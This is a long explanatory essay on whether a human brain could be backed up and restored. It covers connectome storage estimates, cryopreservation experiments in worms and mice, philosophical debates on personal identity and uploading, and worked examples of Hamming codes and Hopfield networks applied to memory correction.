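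Prices may well keep falling. In expansion microscopy, researchers swell the tissue until an ordinary light microscope can show its details. Light microscopes are faster than electron microscopes and can also show which molecules are present. Researchers can also add molecular "barcodes" that let software match two distant pieces of the same neuron without tracing the path between them. The next target for mouse tissue is ten cubic millimetres, or 2–3% of the animal's brain. Mapping a complete mouse brain looks realistic for a large and patient team, but a human brain is well over two thousand times larger.

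### How much storage a brain would need

The size of the raw images is easy to work out. The human fragment produced about 1.4 petabytes for one cubic millimetre, and a human brain has a volume of about 1.2 million cubic millimetres:

1.4 petabytes × 1,200,000 ≈ 1.7 million petabytes = 1.7 zettabytes

A zettabyte is a billion terabytes, so the images would fill 1.7 billion one-terabyte drives. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate a similar 2 to 2.8 zettabytes. They also report compression methods that shrink such images by a factor of up to 128, which could reduce 1.7 zettabytes to about 13 exabytes, or 13 million terabytes. Storing that much would be expensive, but it is conceivable that someone would pay for it.

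Imaging a human brain would be harder than storing the images. According to *On human nanoscale synaptome*, a paper on the storage needs of a human synapse map, imaging one cubic millimetre of mouse cortex took five microscopes almost six months. At that speed, imaging a whole human brain would take about 300,000 microscopes ten years.

Someone who only wanted to back up the strengths of the connections could delete the images after tracing the connections, since the images mostly show membrane, fluid and the insides of cells. One byte per synapse is enough to record 256 levels of strength, so the strengths of 100 trillion synapses would fit into 100 terabytes, about 17 million times less than the raw images take up.

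A list of synapse strengths is useless unless it also records which neurons each synapse connects. Identifying one neuron out of 86 billion takes 37 bits. If the file groups synapses by the neuron that sends the signal, each entry needs 37 bits for the receiving neuron and 8 for the strength, and the table for an entire human brain comes to about 560 terabytes. That is less than half the space taken up by the pictures of that one cubic millimetre.

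Storage is therefore not a serious obstacle if the table contains everything that matters. If memories also depend on where particular proteins are, or on chemical changes inside the cell, the table is missing information needed to preserve them. An electron microscope records little of this information in the first place.

### Does the structure hold the memories?

Abraham, Jones and Glanzman (2019), in *Is plasticity of synapses the mechanism of long-term memory storage?*, found that the vast majority of studies supported a role for synapses in memory storage, but that conclusive evidence was still missing. Other candidates for storing memories include the excitability of the whole neuron, the insulation around its fibres and chemical marks on its DNA.

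Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues surveyed neuroscientists to find out how far they agree about this. Between August and October 2024 they emailed 305 researchers who had published on the physical traces of memory and 4,125 people listed in the abstracts of a computational neuroscience conference. They offered $75 gift cards to the memory specialists and $20 gift cards to the others. Among people whose addresses worked, 33 specialists (12.1%) and 279 others (7.3%) responded, but about a quarter of these 312 people did not finish the survey.

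Most respondents (70.5%) agreed that long-term memories consist primarily of lasting changes in connections and synaptic strengths rather than molecular details. But only 45.6% agreed that sufficiently advanced science could read even one specific memory, such as a password or the route through a maze, from a static snapshot of a brain; 32.1% disagreed. The hypothetical snapshot included every biomolecule, so it was far more detailed than any existing connectome.

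These answers are compatible, because a person can believe that a disk holds a document and still doubt that anyone could read it without knowing the file format. When Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues asked what else a reader of memories might need, 46.5% chose recordings of changing brain activity and 43.0% chose information about the animal's experiences and mental states. Although most respondents thought that molecular details were secondary, most also thought that a reader would have to measure the types and locations of at least some individual biomolecules. If they are right, the 560-terabyte table may not contain enough information for anyone to read memories from it.

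The survey also asked about aldehyde-stabilised cryopreservation, in which technicians fix a brain with chemicals similar to those used for microscopy and then store it at very low temperature. Respondents had to assume that the procedure had worked perfectly on a laboratory animal. They gave a median estimate of 41% for the chance that the brain would keep enough information to decode at least some memories. The answers clustered around 10% and 75%, so few respondents seem to have held the median view. For the chance of building an emulation that reproduced the animal's long-term memory behaviour, the median estimate was 40% if researchers had only the brain's structure and general data about the species, and 62% if they had also recorded from that animal's own cells while it was alive.

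These estimates are untested opinions. Researchers have preserved animal brains with this procedure but have not decoded a memory from one or emulated one. Even some respondents who agreed that memories lie mainly in synaptic connections commented that it could "go either way" or that their answer was "wild speculation". Low response rates may also have skewed the results, although the invitation mentioned only the neuroscience of memory, so people could not have joined because they liked brain preservation. Kendziorra, one of the authors, works at the European Biostasis Foundation, which has an interest in the subject. The memory specialists were more doubtful about decoding, with a median estimate of 30% against 50% for the others, but there were too few of them for the difference to be statistically significant. Still, the survey is good evidence that neuroscientists do not regard it as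 settled that a structural copy would contain a person's memories, and that few of them regard the idea as crazy.

### Vita-More's worms and other preserved nervous systems

Vita-More co-wrote the study of trained roundworms described earlier, *Persistence of Long-Term Memory in Vitrified and Revived Caenorhabditis elegans* (Vita-More and Barranco, 2015). Vitrifying tissue means cooling it into a glass-like solid, with chemicals that stop ice crystals from forming and tearing the cells.

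Vita-More and Barranco exposed newly hatched worms to benzaldehyde, which smells of almonds, every hour for eight hours. A day later they vitrified the worms and kept them in liquid nitrogen for half an hour. Five days after the training, when the revived worms had become adults, the researchers put them in the middle of a dish with benzaldehyde at one end and scored how far they moved towards it. Worms like the smell even without training, so the comparison with untrained worms is essential. Trained worms responded about twice as strongly as untrained ones, whether or not they had been vitrified. The highest average score, 4.23, came from trained worms that had stayed warm, and the lowest, 1.34, from untrained worms that had also stayed warm. Giving other groups the protective chemicals without cooling them made no difference either.

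Vita-More and Barranco also froze some trained worms slowly. Only about a fifth survived, compared with nearly all the vitrified ones, but the survivors remembered the smell just as well.

The experiment is neat, and it shows that a learned preference can outlast a complete halt in a small animal's life. It offers much less support for a human backup. This kind of learning depends on a single pair of neurons in the worm, and Vita-More and Barranco say they cannot tell whether the memory survived in the synapses or in some chemical state. Alcor, a cryonics organisation, paid for the work. Radomski and Vita-More (2026) acknowledge in *Extending biostasis to pregnancy*, a paper on preserving pregnant patients, that nobody has independently replicated the result and that it is not direct evidence about mammalian brains.

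This study also differs from a backup because no information was copied out of the worms. The researchers stored the original animals, and those same animals still had the memory when they woke up. A preserved brain is likewise the only copy, so if the freezer fails, there is nothing to restore it from.

Preservation of mammalian brain tissue has recently improved. In *Functional recovery of the adult murine hippocampus after cryopreservation by vitrification*, German, Akdaş and colleagues (2026) studied slices of mouse hippocampus, a region essential for forming memories. They loaded the slices, each about a third of a millimetre thick, with a strong mixture of protective chemicals, cooled them to −196 °C and kept them cold for up to a week. After rewarming, the neurons fired and passed signals to one another. The synapses could still undergo long-term potentiation, a lasting increase in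 strength after intense stimulation that most neuroscientists regard as part of the basis of learning. In one well-studied pathway the increase was 38%, compared with 58% in fresh slices, though the difference was not quite statistically significant.

German and colleagues then tried whole mouse brains, which they vitrified inside the skull and stored for up to eight days. This was much harder because the chemicals drew water out of the brain and shrank it badly. Only about one attempt in three gave usable tissue, so the good results come from the best cases. They did not revive any animals, and they observed slices of the brains for hours rather than days because such slices deteriorate anyway. They also warn against applying the results to large organs or to people who have already died.

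They also did not test whether the tissue had kept any particular memory. Long-term potentiation after rewarming indicates that synapses can still change, but a backup depends on whether they have kept the strengths they had before cooling. Testing that would take something like the worm experiment on a mouse that had learned a maze. Radomski and Vita-More mention a preprint that reports well-preserved fine structure in vitrified animal and human brains, again with shrinkage. The preprint came from researchers at Alcor and the company 21st Century Medicine, and it had not passed peer review when Radomski and Vita-More wrote.

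### Why a continuous backup is a different task

Every technique that can map a brain synapse by synapse works on dead tissue. The chemicals that preserve the brain permanently stop its metabolism. Electron microscopy also requires slicing the brain, because electrons can pass through only a very thin layer. Expansion microscopy and high-resolution X-ray imaging also start with removed and treated tissue. The woman with epilepsy survived the loss of a cubic millimetre of cortex, but no one could survive the removal of the whole brain, which is about 1.2 million cubic millimetres.

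Scanners that work on living people do not come close to replacing these methods. A magnetic resonance scanner that measures one value per cubic millimetre gives a single number for a volume in which the human map shows 150 million synapses. A person could therefore have a structural backup made only once, at or after death. It could not give her an earlier copy to fall back on, which is what most people want from a backup.

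Vita-More's continuous backup would have to run while the owner walks around, and the science of recording from living brains is at a much earlier stage. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, nobody has recorded more than 90% of the neurons in any animal at once. The best attempts cover about 80% of the brain in larval zebrafish and about half of the neurons in the worm. In mice, researchers can follow about a million neurons, or roughly 1% of the brain. They usually have to hold the animal's head still, the recordings last minutes or hours, and the imaging is often too slow to catch individual signals. Recordings from single human neurons come from patients who need electrodes for medical reasons and cover only tiny regions.

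The amount of data would be manageable by comparison. A device that recorded 200 times a second whether each of 86 billion neurons had fired, using one bit per neuron each time, would produce about 2.2 terabytes a second, or 186 petabytes a day. Over eighty years that comes to about 5.4 zettabytes, roughly the size of three sets of raw images of the brain. Neurons are silent most of the time, so compression would greatly reduce the total. But the device would still have to reach every neuron without destroying the tissue in between, and nobody has a design for that. Zanichelli and colleagues expect complete recordings of mammalian brains to remain extremely challenging for the foreseeable future because of physical limits. They do not think structural mapping faces the same limits, since imaging dead tissue can take as long as necessary.

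A perfect recording of brain activity would also miss much of what people want to save. If someone had the device fitted at forty, it would capture a memory from when she was six only if she recalled it afterwards. Researchers could in principle work out the connections between neurons from the recorded activity, but Zanichelli and colleagues note that passive recordings often fit many different sets of connections equally well.

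Most backup programs make one full copy and then save only what has changed. A brain backup could not combine a structural map with a running log of changes in this way, because making the first full copy would kill the owner, leaving no further changes to log.

### Restoring the copy to a computer

A scan that destroys the brain leaves no brain to restore the backup to, so most advocates of structural backups propose restoring it on a computer. Whole brain emulation, also called mind uploading, would use the map from the scan to build a working model of that particular brain. Whether the model would be the person who died is a separate question from whether anyone could build it.

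A connectome shows how a brain's neurons are wired together, but not the electrical properties of each neuron, the rules by which each synapse changes with use, or the effects of neuromodulators, chemicals that alter how entire circuits respond. At present, modellers have to estimate these from other animals or leave them out. A model without working rules for synaptic change might have old memories but be unable to form new ones.

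Progress has come mostly from work on small animals. Models based on the adult fly's connectome have correctly predicted how neurons respond in circuits for feeding and grooming. Worm models with simulated bodies can reproduce simple behaviours. Engineers have also run simulations approaching the size of a human brain on large computer clusters, but these used simplified neurons and did not reproduce any real person's wiring. Zanichelli and colleagues rated existing models in ten respects, and none scored highly in all of them.

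The worm C. elegans suggests that mapping a brain's wiring is not the main difficulty in emulating it. The worm has only about 300 neurons, and researchers have had its wiring diagram since 1986. The median respondent in the survey by Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues expected the first worm emulation around 2045, almost sixty years after the map. The median dates were 2065 for a mouse and 2125 for a human, with a 10% chance of a human emulation by 2075.

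These dates may be too late. Zanichelli and colleagues think that fewer than 500 people in the world work directly on brain emulation, so progress with the worm may be slow partly because so few people work on it. AI has already made tracing much cheaper, and it could speed up the modelling too. But cheaper tracing would not help much with the worm, because its map is already complete. Its modellers lack measurements of how the individual neurons and synapses behave.

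### Restoring the copy to a living brain

Vita-More's journal essay is about a living person whose memory is failing, so the backup would have to be restored to her own brain. Nobody has a method for doing that, even in a worm.

The closest existing work to restoring a memory from a backup uses optogenetics, a technique in which researchers genetically alter neurons so that light switches them on or off. In 2012 a team tagged neurons that had been active while mice learned to fear a place, and later made the mice show fear by shining light on the same cells. The tagged cells still held the memory, and the light only triggered it. Later experiments erased memories, linked them together and created false ones. None of these teams set individual synapses to match a map of a lost memory.

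Restoring a whole brain in that way would mean adjusting up to 100 trillion synapses, many of which might have disappeared along with the neurons they connected. A device that corrected a million synapses per second would need more than three years, and the brain would keep changing during that time.

Even restoring a single memory could erase others, because the same synapse may contribute to many memories. Restoring a whole disk from last year's backup erases this year's files, and returning synapses to their old strengths would presumably erase much of what the person had learned since. A woman who recovered the memory of her wedding this way might lose the names of her grandchildren. To avoid this, the device would have to distinguish the synaptic changes that belonged to the forgotten memory from those that belonged to later ones.

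## Whether a restored backup would be the same person

In *Strategic Sustainable Brain*, Vita-More gives a reason for protecting the brain that bears directly on backups: "our memories build our identities". Identity can mean a person's character and her sense of who she is. Memories help to build that, which is part of why dementia is so distressing. But philosophers who write about personal identity usually mean what makes a person at one time the very same person as someone at another time. A man who has forgotten his wedding has lost part of his identity in the everyday sense, but he is still the man who got married.

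Vita-More's premise is most plausible in the everyday sense, where it supports using a backup to treat forgetting. Anyone who hopes to survive death through a backup also needs a claim about the philosophers' sense. Chalmers (2014), in *Mind Uploading*, divides the hope of surviving as an upload into two questions: whether the upload would be conscious, and whether it would be the person who was scanned. The discussion below starts with identity and assumes for now that the copy is conscious.

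### A backup made on Monday

Suppose a clinic scans Ruth's brain on Monday in enough detail to copy it, without harming her. No existing scanner can do this. On Wednesday she accepts a job in Lisbon. On Friday a car kills her. On Saturday the clinic loads Monday's scan into an artificial brain, in a body much like Ruth's. The woman who sits up remembers lying down in the scanner and recognises Ruth's husband, but she has never heard of the job in Lisbon.

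Pattern theorists think Ruth has survived. Kurzweil's main reason, quoted in a Nautilus excerpt from Susan Schneider's book *Artificial You*, is that the body constantly replaces its matter. Even neurons, he writes, change all their molecules within a month, so what lasts must be the way the matter is organised. He compares himself to "the pattern that water makes in a stream". Moravec made a similar case in *Mind Children* (1988), which Filiss criticises in an essay on The Anarchist Library. Moravec typed "I am not jelly" and pointed out that it remained a single message as it passed through his computer and into thousands of books. He thought a person was like the message, not the paper.

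Pattern theorists have to allow for some change. Ruth's pattern changed when she took the job, so the woman in the clinic matches Monday's Ruth better than Ruth did on Friday. Nobody thinks that accepting a job ends a life, so being the same person cannot require an exact match.

People who identify a person with her brain or her living body would say that Ruth died on Friday, when her brain and body stopped. On their view, the woman in the clinic is a new person who is badly mistaken about her past. Kurzweil's point about molecules doesn't undermine their view, because hardly anyone thinks that survival requires the same atoms. A tree that grows new leaves is the same tree because one living thing keeps going. This view also fits the way we normally keep track of people, including surgical patients who wake up as themselves after deep cooling has stopped the electrical activity in their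 brains.

The bodily view is less convincing if we imagine surgeons removing everything except a working brain. Weber uses this case in *Selective Optimism about Mind-Uploading* to suggest that a person can outlive the rest of her organism. Her mental life would continue, and it is hard to deny that she would too. The brain may therefore matter because of the mind it supports.

On the psychological view, a person survives as long as her later memories, intentions and character descend from her earlier ones. Weber distinguishes two versions. In the wide version, any cause will do, including a scan and a computer file, so Ruth survives with four days missing. The narrow version requires the same brain, or at least the same continuing "mental hardware", to carry her mental life forward, so Ruth is dead. Weber thinks the narrow version has the best claim to be the standard view among philosophers.

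Derek Parfit, in *Reasons and Persons* (1984), denied that identity is what matters. He discussed a case in which the two halves of a brain end up in separate bodies and both keep working. The two resulting people cannot both be the original person, because they are different people. Yet if only one half had kept working, most of us would say that the patient had survived, and it would be odd if the success of the second half killed him. As Chalmers explains, Parfit concluded that we should care about a relation that can link one person to two later people.

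On Parfit's view, Monday's Ruth got most of what she had reason to want. Friday's Ruth did a little worse, because the woman in the clinic kept nothing from her last four days. But a concussion can also erase memories of the days before it, and people don't mourn that loss as a death.

In a reply to his critics, Chalmers writes that he suspects Parfit's position is unstable. If there is no deep fact about survival, it is hard to explain why memory links should give anyone a special reason to care about a future person. Chalmers is tempted by the extreme conclusion that they give no such reason, but admits that he finds this kind of concern impossible to abandon.

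These disagreements affect how often someone should make a backup. On Parfit's view, a scan from an hour before the crash would be much better than one from ten years before it, which favours Vita-More's continuous recording. If the bodily view is right, even a continuous backup would not save Ruth, although her husband might still be glad to have it.

### If the original survives

Now suppose the car only breaks Ruth's leg and the clinic restores the backup by mistake. On Saturday evening, two women remember Ruth's wedding. The woman in hospital has a job in Lisbon, and the woman restored from the backup is asking for her house keys.

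If having the right pattern is enough to be Ruth, both women are Ruth and are therefore the same person, although only one of them has a broken leg. Moravec could reply that there is one Ruth in two copies, like one message in two books. Burning one book would leave the message intact, but the woman in hospital would be unlikely to agree that killing her was equally harmless.

In *Could You Merge With AI?*, Turner and Schneider (2020) object that a mind is not a program, because a program is abstract, like an equation, whereas a mind exists in time and makes things happen. A pattern theorist could answer that a person is one run of a program. That is more sensible, but the restored backup is a second run, so the woman in the clinic is not Ruth.

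The wide psychological view has the same problem unless its defenders add a rule for choosing between candidates. "Closest-continuer" theorists hold that a person survives as whoever is most closely related to her later on. They can say that Ruth is the woman in hospital if that woman lives, and the woman in the clinic if she doesn't. But then the identity of the woman in the clinic depends on whether paramedics across town save the original. If the original lay in a coma on Saturday and died on Sunday, the copy would apparently become Ruth overnight, even though nothing had happened to the copy.

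The case is easy for the bodily view and the narrow psychological view, because only the woman in hospital has Ruth's brain. Parfit avoids the contradiction because he doesn't claim that either woman must be identical to Monday's Ruth, but his view doesn't settle who keeps the house and the husband. Chalmers observes that most people would give the original's possessions and friends to the biological survivor, which is awkward if both women have survived in the sense that matters.

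Chalmers uses cases like this in an argument that a person would not survive destructive uploading. If the copy is not the original person while the original is alive, it is hard to see why the original's death would make the copy that person. The argument is especially strong against backups. Ruth lived for four days after the scan, during which the file was plainly a copy and not Ruth herself, and her death did not change the file.

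Schneider makes the point with Robert Sawyer's novel *Mindscan*. Jake Sullivan, who has an inoperable brain tumour, pays a company to transfer his mind to an android. He climbs out of the scanner and realises that he is still the man with the tumour. Anyone who has a backup made would leave the clinic in much the same position, though unlike Jake she might have expected it.

Philosophers disagree about all of this. Chalmers reports a 2009 survey of 931 philosophers that asked about a teletransporter that destroys a person and builds a duplicate from new matter. Respondents could also say they were unsure or reject the question. The "further-fact" view in the table is that identity involves something beyond the physical and psychological facts, as it might if people had souls.

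| View of personal identity | Accepted or leaned towards it | Of these, called teletransportation survival | Of these, called it death |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychological | 34% | 67% | 22% |
| Biological | 17% | 12% | 70% |
| Further-fact | 12% | 33% | 47% |
| All respondents | | 38% | 31% |

The survey didn't ask about uploading or backups. A backup seems like a harder case than teletransportation, because it leaves out everything since the last scan.

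### Schneider and Corabi against Chalmers

Schneider and the philosopher Joseph Corabi argued in 2012 that people would probably not survive uploading. In their view, destructive uploading would move a person from one place to another, such as from Australia to a computer in America, without her passing through the places between, and ordinary objects do not move like that.

Chalmers replies that some objects can change location without following a continuous path. He imagines that Yale University's eighteenth-century move to New Haven happened by decree, in which case the university never travelled along the road. Databases can also move this way. These examples refute the rule that every object must follow a continuous path. But officials can decide where a university is located, and they cannot move a person by decree. Chalmers himself warns against drawing conclusions about people from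 the ship of Theseus, whose owners replace its planks one by one, because the question of whether it remains the same ship may be merely verbal. The same warning seems to apply to the Yale example.

His stronger argument is about gradual replacement. Suppose engineers replace 1% of Dave's brain each month with silicon circuits that respond to every signal exactly as the old tissue did. The argument has two premises:

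1. After each month's replacement, Dave is the same person as he was the month before.
2. If every month's Dave is the same person as the previous month's, then the Dave of month 100 is the original Dave.

It follows that Dave survives with no biological brain at all. The second premise is hard to fault, since identity carries over from one step to the next. Denying the first means accepting that replacing a small part of the brain can kill someone, and Chalmers adds that the part could be as small as a single neuron. He also points out that Dave can stay conscious throughout a gradual process, and he regards an unbroken stream of consciousness as a very strong reason to think that the same person survives.

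According to Chalmers, Corabi and Schneider answer that gradual uploading also includes a "dramatic moment" when the computer assembles the data and a new being is born. He thinks they have misunderstood the procedure, and he seems to be right. The silicon parts work inside Dave's brain from the start, so the system goes from 99% biological to 98% and so on, and nobody assembles anything at the end.

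They also argue that if a gradual process could preserve someone's stream of consciousness, engineers could run that process to two places at once, which brings back the problem of the two Ruths. Chalmers doubts that this is easy, since each new part has to work together with the remaining brain. A second set of parts that merely recorded the brain's activity would be "a backup copy" and would not count. This helps his case for gradual replacement but weakens the case for backups, because Ruth's file played no part in the working of her brain on Monday.

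The first premise is still open to doubt. An argument of the same form would prove that removing one grain at a time never destroys a heap of sand. Schneider thinks that if the self depends on a working brain, someone who replaced too much of it would die at some point in the process, though not necessarily at an exact moment. She calls this "brain drain". Chalmers objects that the ordinary turnover of matter in our brains might then be killing us too. But the body replaces its own molecules as part of staying alive, and installing silicon is not obviously the same kind of change. A defender of the bodily view can therefore hold that we survive ordinary turnover but not replacement with silicon.

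Turner and Schneider imagine a shop that sells an upgrade called Merge, which moves all of a customer's mental functions to the cloud over five years. If the brain view is right, the customer dies at some point during those five years without her friends noticing. No clinical trial could rule this out, because a conscious replacement would have all her memories and would sincerely report that she felt fine. Chalmers predicts that people will come to trust gradual uploading once their friends have been through it. They probably will, but they would do so whether or not their friends had survived.

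Even if a person would survive gradual replacement of their brain, they may not survive being restored from a backup. Chalmers suggests speeding up the replacement from years to hours to seconds, until the whole brain changes at once, and he sees no obvious point at which survival would stop. Weber, however, holds that an object persists only if its earlier states cause its later ones from within. In his example, an object has 100 parts, and a new part needs three units of time to become properly incorporated. Swapping one part per unit of time leaves 97 parts old or incorporated after ten units. Swapping ten per unit leaves 70, and swapping all of them at once leaves none. So Weber thinks it is reasonable to expect to survive gradual replacement but not scanning and copying.

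Weber's argument depends on incorporation taking time. If a silicon neuron works perfectly from the first millisecond, it is unclear why it should count as new after that. But even if he is wrong about very fast replacement, that objection does not apply to Ruth's backup, which spent five days in storage and took over from a brain that was already dead.

If people survive general anaesthesia, survival does not require an unbroken stream of consciousness. Carboncopies' *The Stream of Consciousness and Personal Identity* makes a similar point about medical cases, and proposes that identity rests on a person's present memories. But patients under anaesthesia keep both their brains and their memories, so these cases don't show which of the two made them the same people afterwards.

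### Whether the copy would be conscious

A copy could behave exactly like Ruth and have no experiences. Functionalists think consciousness depends on how a system works, so in their view a good enough copy would be conscious whatever it was made of. Biological theorists think consciousness depends on living tissue or something very like it.

Chalmers defends functionalism with the same thought experiment about gradual replacement. As silicon replaces Dave's neurons, his consciousness must vanish suddenly, fade or remain. If it vanished suddenly, replacing a single neuron would end a full mental life. If it faded, Dave might at some stage see only in black and white while insisting that his colour vision was perfect. Chalmers finds both outcomes implausible and concludes that consciousness would remain.

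The argument assumes that the silicon parts match the old ones perfectly, which may not be possible. If they do, Dave would say that nothing had changed, whatever happened to his experience. A biological theorist can accept the strange conclusion that Dave would be badly wrong about his own mind, because the engineers built the new parts to produce the same reports as before.

Schneider would rather test on patients whether chips can support consciousness. If people who received chips in the parts of the brain responsible for consciousness reported that some experience had disappeared, that would suggest that such chips were the wrong material. The test could detect a bad chip but would be less informative about a perfect one, since a patient with perfect replacements would report normal experience whether or not they had it.

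The historian Michael Bess argues in *The Implausibility of Transmigrating Human Consciousness into a Machine Body* that a momentary recording of the brain's activity no more captures a person than a millisecond of Beethoven's Fifth captures the symphony. This is a good objection to a snapshot of firing neurons, but it is weaker against a structural copy, because a brain's structure, unlike a millisecond of music, holds traces of what came before.

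Bess also argues that human consciousness depends on a human body and a human social life. Without hormones, pain, hunger, lapses of memory, friends and enemies, he argues, a machine's consciousness would not be recognisably human. He allows that such a machine might still have some sort of consciousness, so his claim is mainly about what kind of mind it would have.

An engineer could try to meet the objection by copying the body too. Bess asks what the point would be, since the result would be just another humanlike person. But someone who wants a backup wants exactly that, and Bess concedes that a replacement body waiting at home would be an advantage to a person about to be hit by a bus. His argument is much stronger against proposals to make the copy superhuman.

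### Restoring only memories

Restoring lost memories to a person's own living brain avoids most of these problems. Suppose Ruth survives the crash but forgets the last ten years, and surgeons can restore those memories from Monday's scan. There is still only one Ruth, and her brain and body continue, so she survives on the bodily view. She also survives on the psychological view, because she regains links with her past. Turner and Schneider recommend similar caution for implants in general, which they say should support intact brain tissue and not replace it.

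Ruth might still wonder whether the restored memories were hers. On the causal theory, which Turner and Schneider call the default view among philosophers, remembering an event requires a causal link from the original experience to the later memory. Ruth's memory of her wedding would have such a link, although part of it would run through a computer. If the clinic filled a gap with a scene that software had invented from her photographs, the scene might feel exactly like a real memory to her, but the link would run through the camera and not through anything she had experienced.

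Restoring old memories could erase later ones, so a very large restoration might raise the problem of identity again. If an eighty-year-old woman were left with only the memories she had at fifty, she would still be the same person on the bodily view. This is less clear on the psychological view, because the procedure would cut most of her links with the person she was the day before. Turner and Schneider warn that radical changes to memory could break continuity.

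Some philosophers hold that a person also needs a story that connects the events of her life. Ruth would have to fit ten recovered years into that story, including the reasons for decisions she had been puzzling over since the crash. A device could arrange the memories for her, but Turner and Schneider suggest that the result might be closer to a biography than an autobiography.

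## Correcting errors in memory

Vita-More carried the phrase "error-correction memory replay" over from the Metabrain into both of her 2006 plans. The term "error correction" has an exact meaning in engineering. Computers correct errors using redundant data stored before the damage occurred, and the method is simple enough to work through by hand. It is much less clear what would count as doing the same for a person.

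### How a computer repairs a damaged bit

The mathematician Richard Hamming published the standard textbook example of an error-correcting code in 1950. His (7,4) code protects four bits (each a 0 or a 1) by adding three check bits, for a total of seven.

Suppose the message is 1011. The code puts these four bits in positions 3, 5, 6 and 7, and reserves positions 1, 2 and 4 for the check bits. Each check bit gives one group of positions an even number of 1s:

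- Positions 1, 3, 5 and 7: the message bits here are 1, 0 and 1, which already make an even number, so position 1 gets a 0.
- Positions 2, 3, 6 and 7: the message bits are 1, 1 and 1, so position 2 gets a 1.
- Positions 4, 5, 6 and 7: the message bits are 0, 1 and 1, so position 4 gets a 0.

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | check | check | message | check | message | message | message |
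| Stored | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| After a fault | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | **0** | 1 |

A fault now flips the bit in position 6. When the computer counts the 1s again, the first group still has an even number, but the other two don't. The check bits of those two groups are in positions 2 and 4, which add up to 6, the position of the fault, so the computer flips that bit back. This works for any single error because every position belongs to a different combination of groups.

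It does not work for two errors. If positions 6 and 7 both flip, only the first group fails, so the computer changes position 1, which was correct, and reads the message as 1000. All three checks then pass. Stronger codes can handle more errors, up to a limit.

The three extra bits make the repair possible, but they must be added before the fault occurs. If the computer had stored only 1011 and later read 1001, it could not detect the error, because 1001 is also a valid message. Adding check bits at that point would only protect the mistake. A code also cannot detect whether the original message was true, so if a clerk types in the wrong date of birth, the code will preserve it.

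A device for correcting memories could correct only those that it had recorded before the error occurred or could check against somebody else's record, such as old letters or photographs.

### How human memory goes wrong

A computer's stored bits normally stay unchanged until something damages them. Human memories are less stable. Most psychologists think people partly rebuild their memory of an event each time they recall it, using stored traces, general knowledge and what they have learned since.

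The psychologist Elizabeth Loftus showed how easily later information can change a memory. In an experiment she published with John Palmer in 1974, students watched a film of a car accident. The researchers asked some of them how fast the cars were going when they "smashed into" each other, and asked others the same question with the word "hit". A week later, they asked the students whether they had seen broken glass, though there was none in the film. Of the 50 students in the "smashed" group, 16 said they had, compared with 7 of the 50 in the "hit" group.

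People can also remember whole events that never happened. In 1995, Loftus and Jacqueline Pickrell gave 24 people short accounts of their childhoods. Relatives had supplied the true stories, and the researchers had added a false one about getting lost in a shopping mall. About a quarter of the participants came to remember the false event at least in part.

Recalling a memory may also allow it to change. In 2000, Karim Nader, Glenn Schafe and Joseph LeDoux taught rats to fear a tone. They later played the tone again and injected the amygdala, a region involved in fear, with a drug that stops cells from making new proteins. Afterwards, the rats showed much less fear of the tone. Rats that received the drug without hearing the tone again stayed afraid. Reactivating the memory had apparently made it unstable for a while, and the brain had to store it again, a process called reconsolidation.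 Studies of people have had mixed results, and nobody knows how often ordinary remembering has this effect.

This complicates anything that replays memories, because a replay is a reminder and might change the memory it was meant to check. The owner may be glad of the change if the recording is accurate, but a misleading recording could do real harm. In 2002, Kimberley Wade and colleagues showed 20 adults a doctored photograph of themselves as children in a hot-air balloon. After three interviews, half of them remembered something about a flight they had never taken.

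### How a network fills in a missing piece

The brain has a kind of built-in error correction, since a few notes can bring back a whole song. In 1982 the physicist John Hopfield described a simple network that can similarly recover a whole stored pattern from part of it, though it sometimes fails.

Each unit in a Hopfield network is either + or − and is connected to every other unit. To store several patterns, the designer sets the strength of each connection to the number of patterns in which its two units match, minus the number in which they differ. To recall a pattern, the network starts from a cue and updates one unit at a time. The unit being updated adds up the values of all the others, each multiplied by the strength of the connection between them, and becomes + if the total is positive or − if it is negative.

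Here is a network of eight units that stores three patterns, A, B and C:

| Unit | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | + | + | + | + | − | − | − | − |
| B | + | + | − | − | + | + | − | − |
| C | + | − | + | − | + | − | + | − |
| Blend (never stored) | + | + | + | − | + | − | − | − |

Suppose the cue is pattern A with the first unit missing. That unit's connections to units 2 to 8 have strengths of 1, 1, −1, 1, −1, −1 and −3. Multiplying each of these by the corresponding value in A gives

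1 + 1 − 1 − 1 + 1 + 1 + 3 = 5

The total is positive, so unit 1 becomes +. The other units keep their values, and the network has recovered the whole of A.

If damage reverses units 4 and 5 of pattern A, the result is the last row of the table. The network stays there because every unit's total has the same sign as its current value. This state is a blend of the stored patterns. It matches each of them in six of the eight units, and each unit has the value found in at least two of A, B and C.

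Hopfield defined a quantity called energy that never rises as the network updates. For this network it is −20 at each stored pattern and −12 at the blend, and the network stays at the blend because leaving would require the energy to rise. An engineer who could measure the energy might take the higher value as a warning, but could not tell from it which of the three memories was the right one.

People make mistakes that look similar. In 1995 experiments by Henry Roediger and Kathleen McDermott, students heard lists of related words such as "bed", "rest", "tired" and "dream", and many later recalled hearing "sleep", which was not on the list. This similarity doesn't prove that the same mechanism is at work, and a real brain is far more complicated than Hopfield's model. But neurons in CA3, a subregion of the hippocampus, connect heavily to one another, and the 2026 review *Advances in neuroprostheses*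 describes CA3 as supporting pattern completion.

Hopfield's network has the same limitation as Hamming's code. Its redundancy is in the connections, which the designer sets when storing the patterns. It can complete a damaged memory but can't recover one that left no trace.

### Three devices that would fit the description

Vita-More's phrase, read most literally, describes a recorder that plays back an accurate account of what happened. Lifelogs already collect the data it would need. Of the three devices, only this one could correct a memory in Hamming's sense, because the record is made before the error occurs. It would be good at showing where someone parked the car, but much less useful for establishing what she was thinking at the time.

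An implant could also prevent errors, rather than correct them, by strengthening storage so that fewer memories fade. Researchers have tested such devices in people.

The third is a checker for contradictions, which Vita-More lists separately as "embedded high-throughput contradiction detectors". Hamming's code works partly by detecting contradictions, since a failed check means that the bits in a group are inconsistent. But Hamming arranged his groups so that the pattern of failed checks would identify the faulty bit, and nobody arranged a person's beliefs that way. If someone remembers locking a door and also remembers finding it open, a detector could report the conflict but could not identify which memory was wrong.

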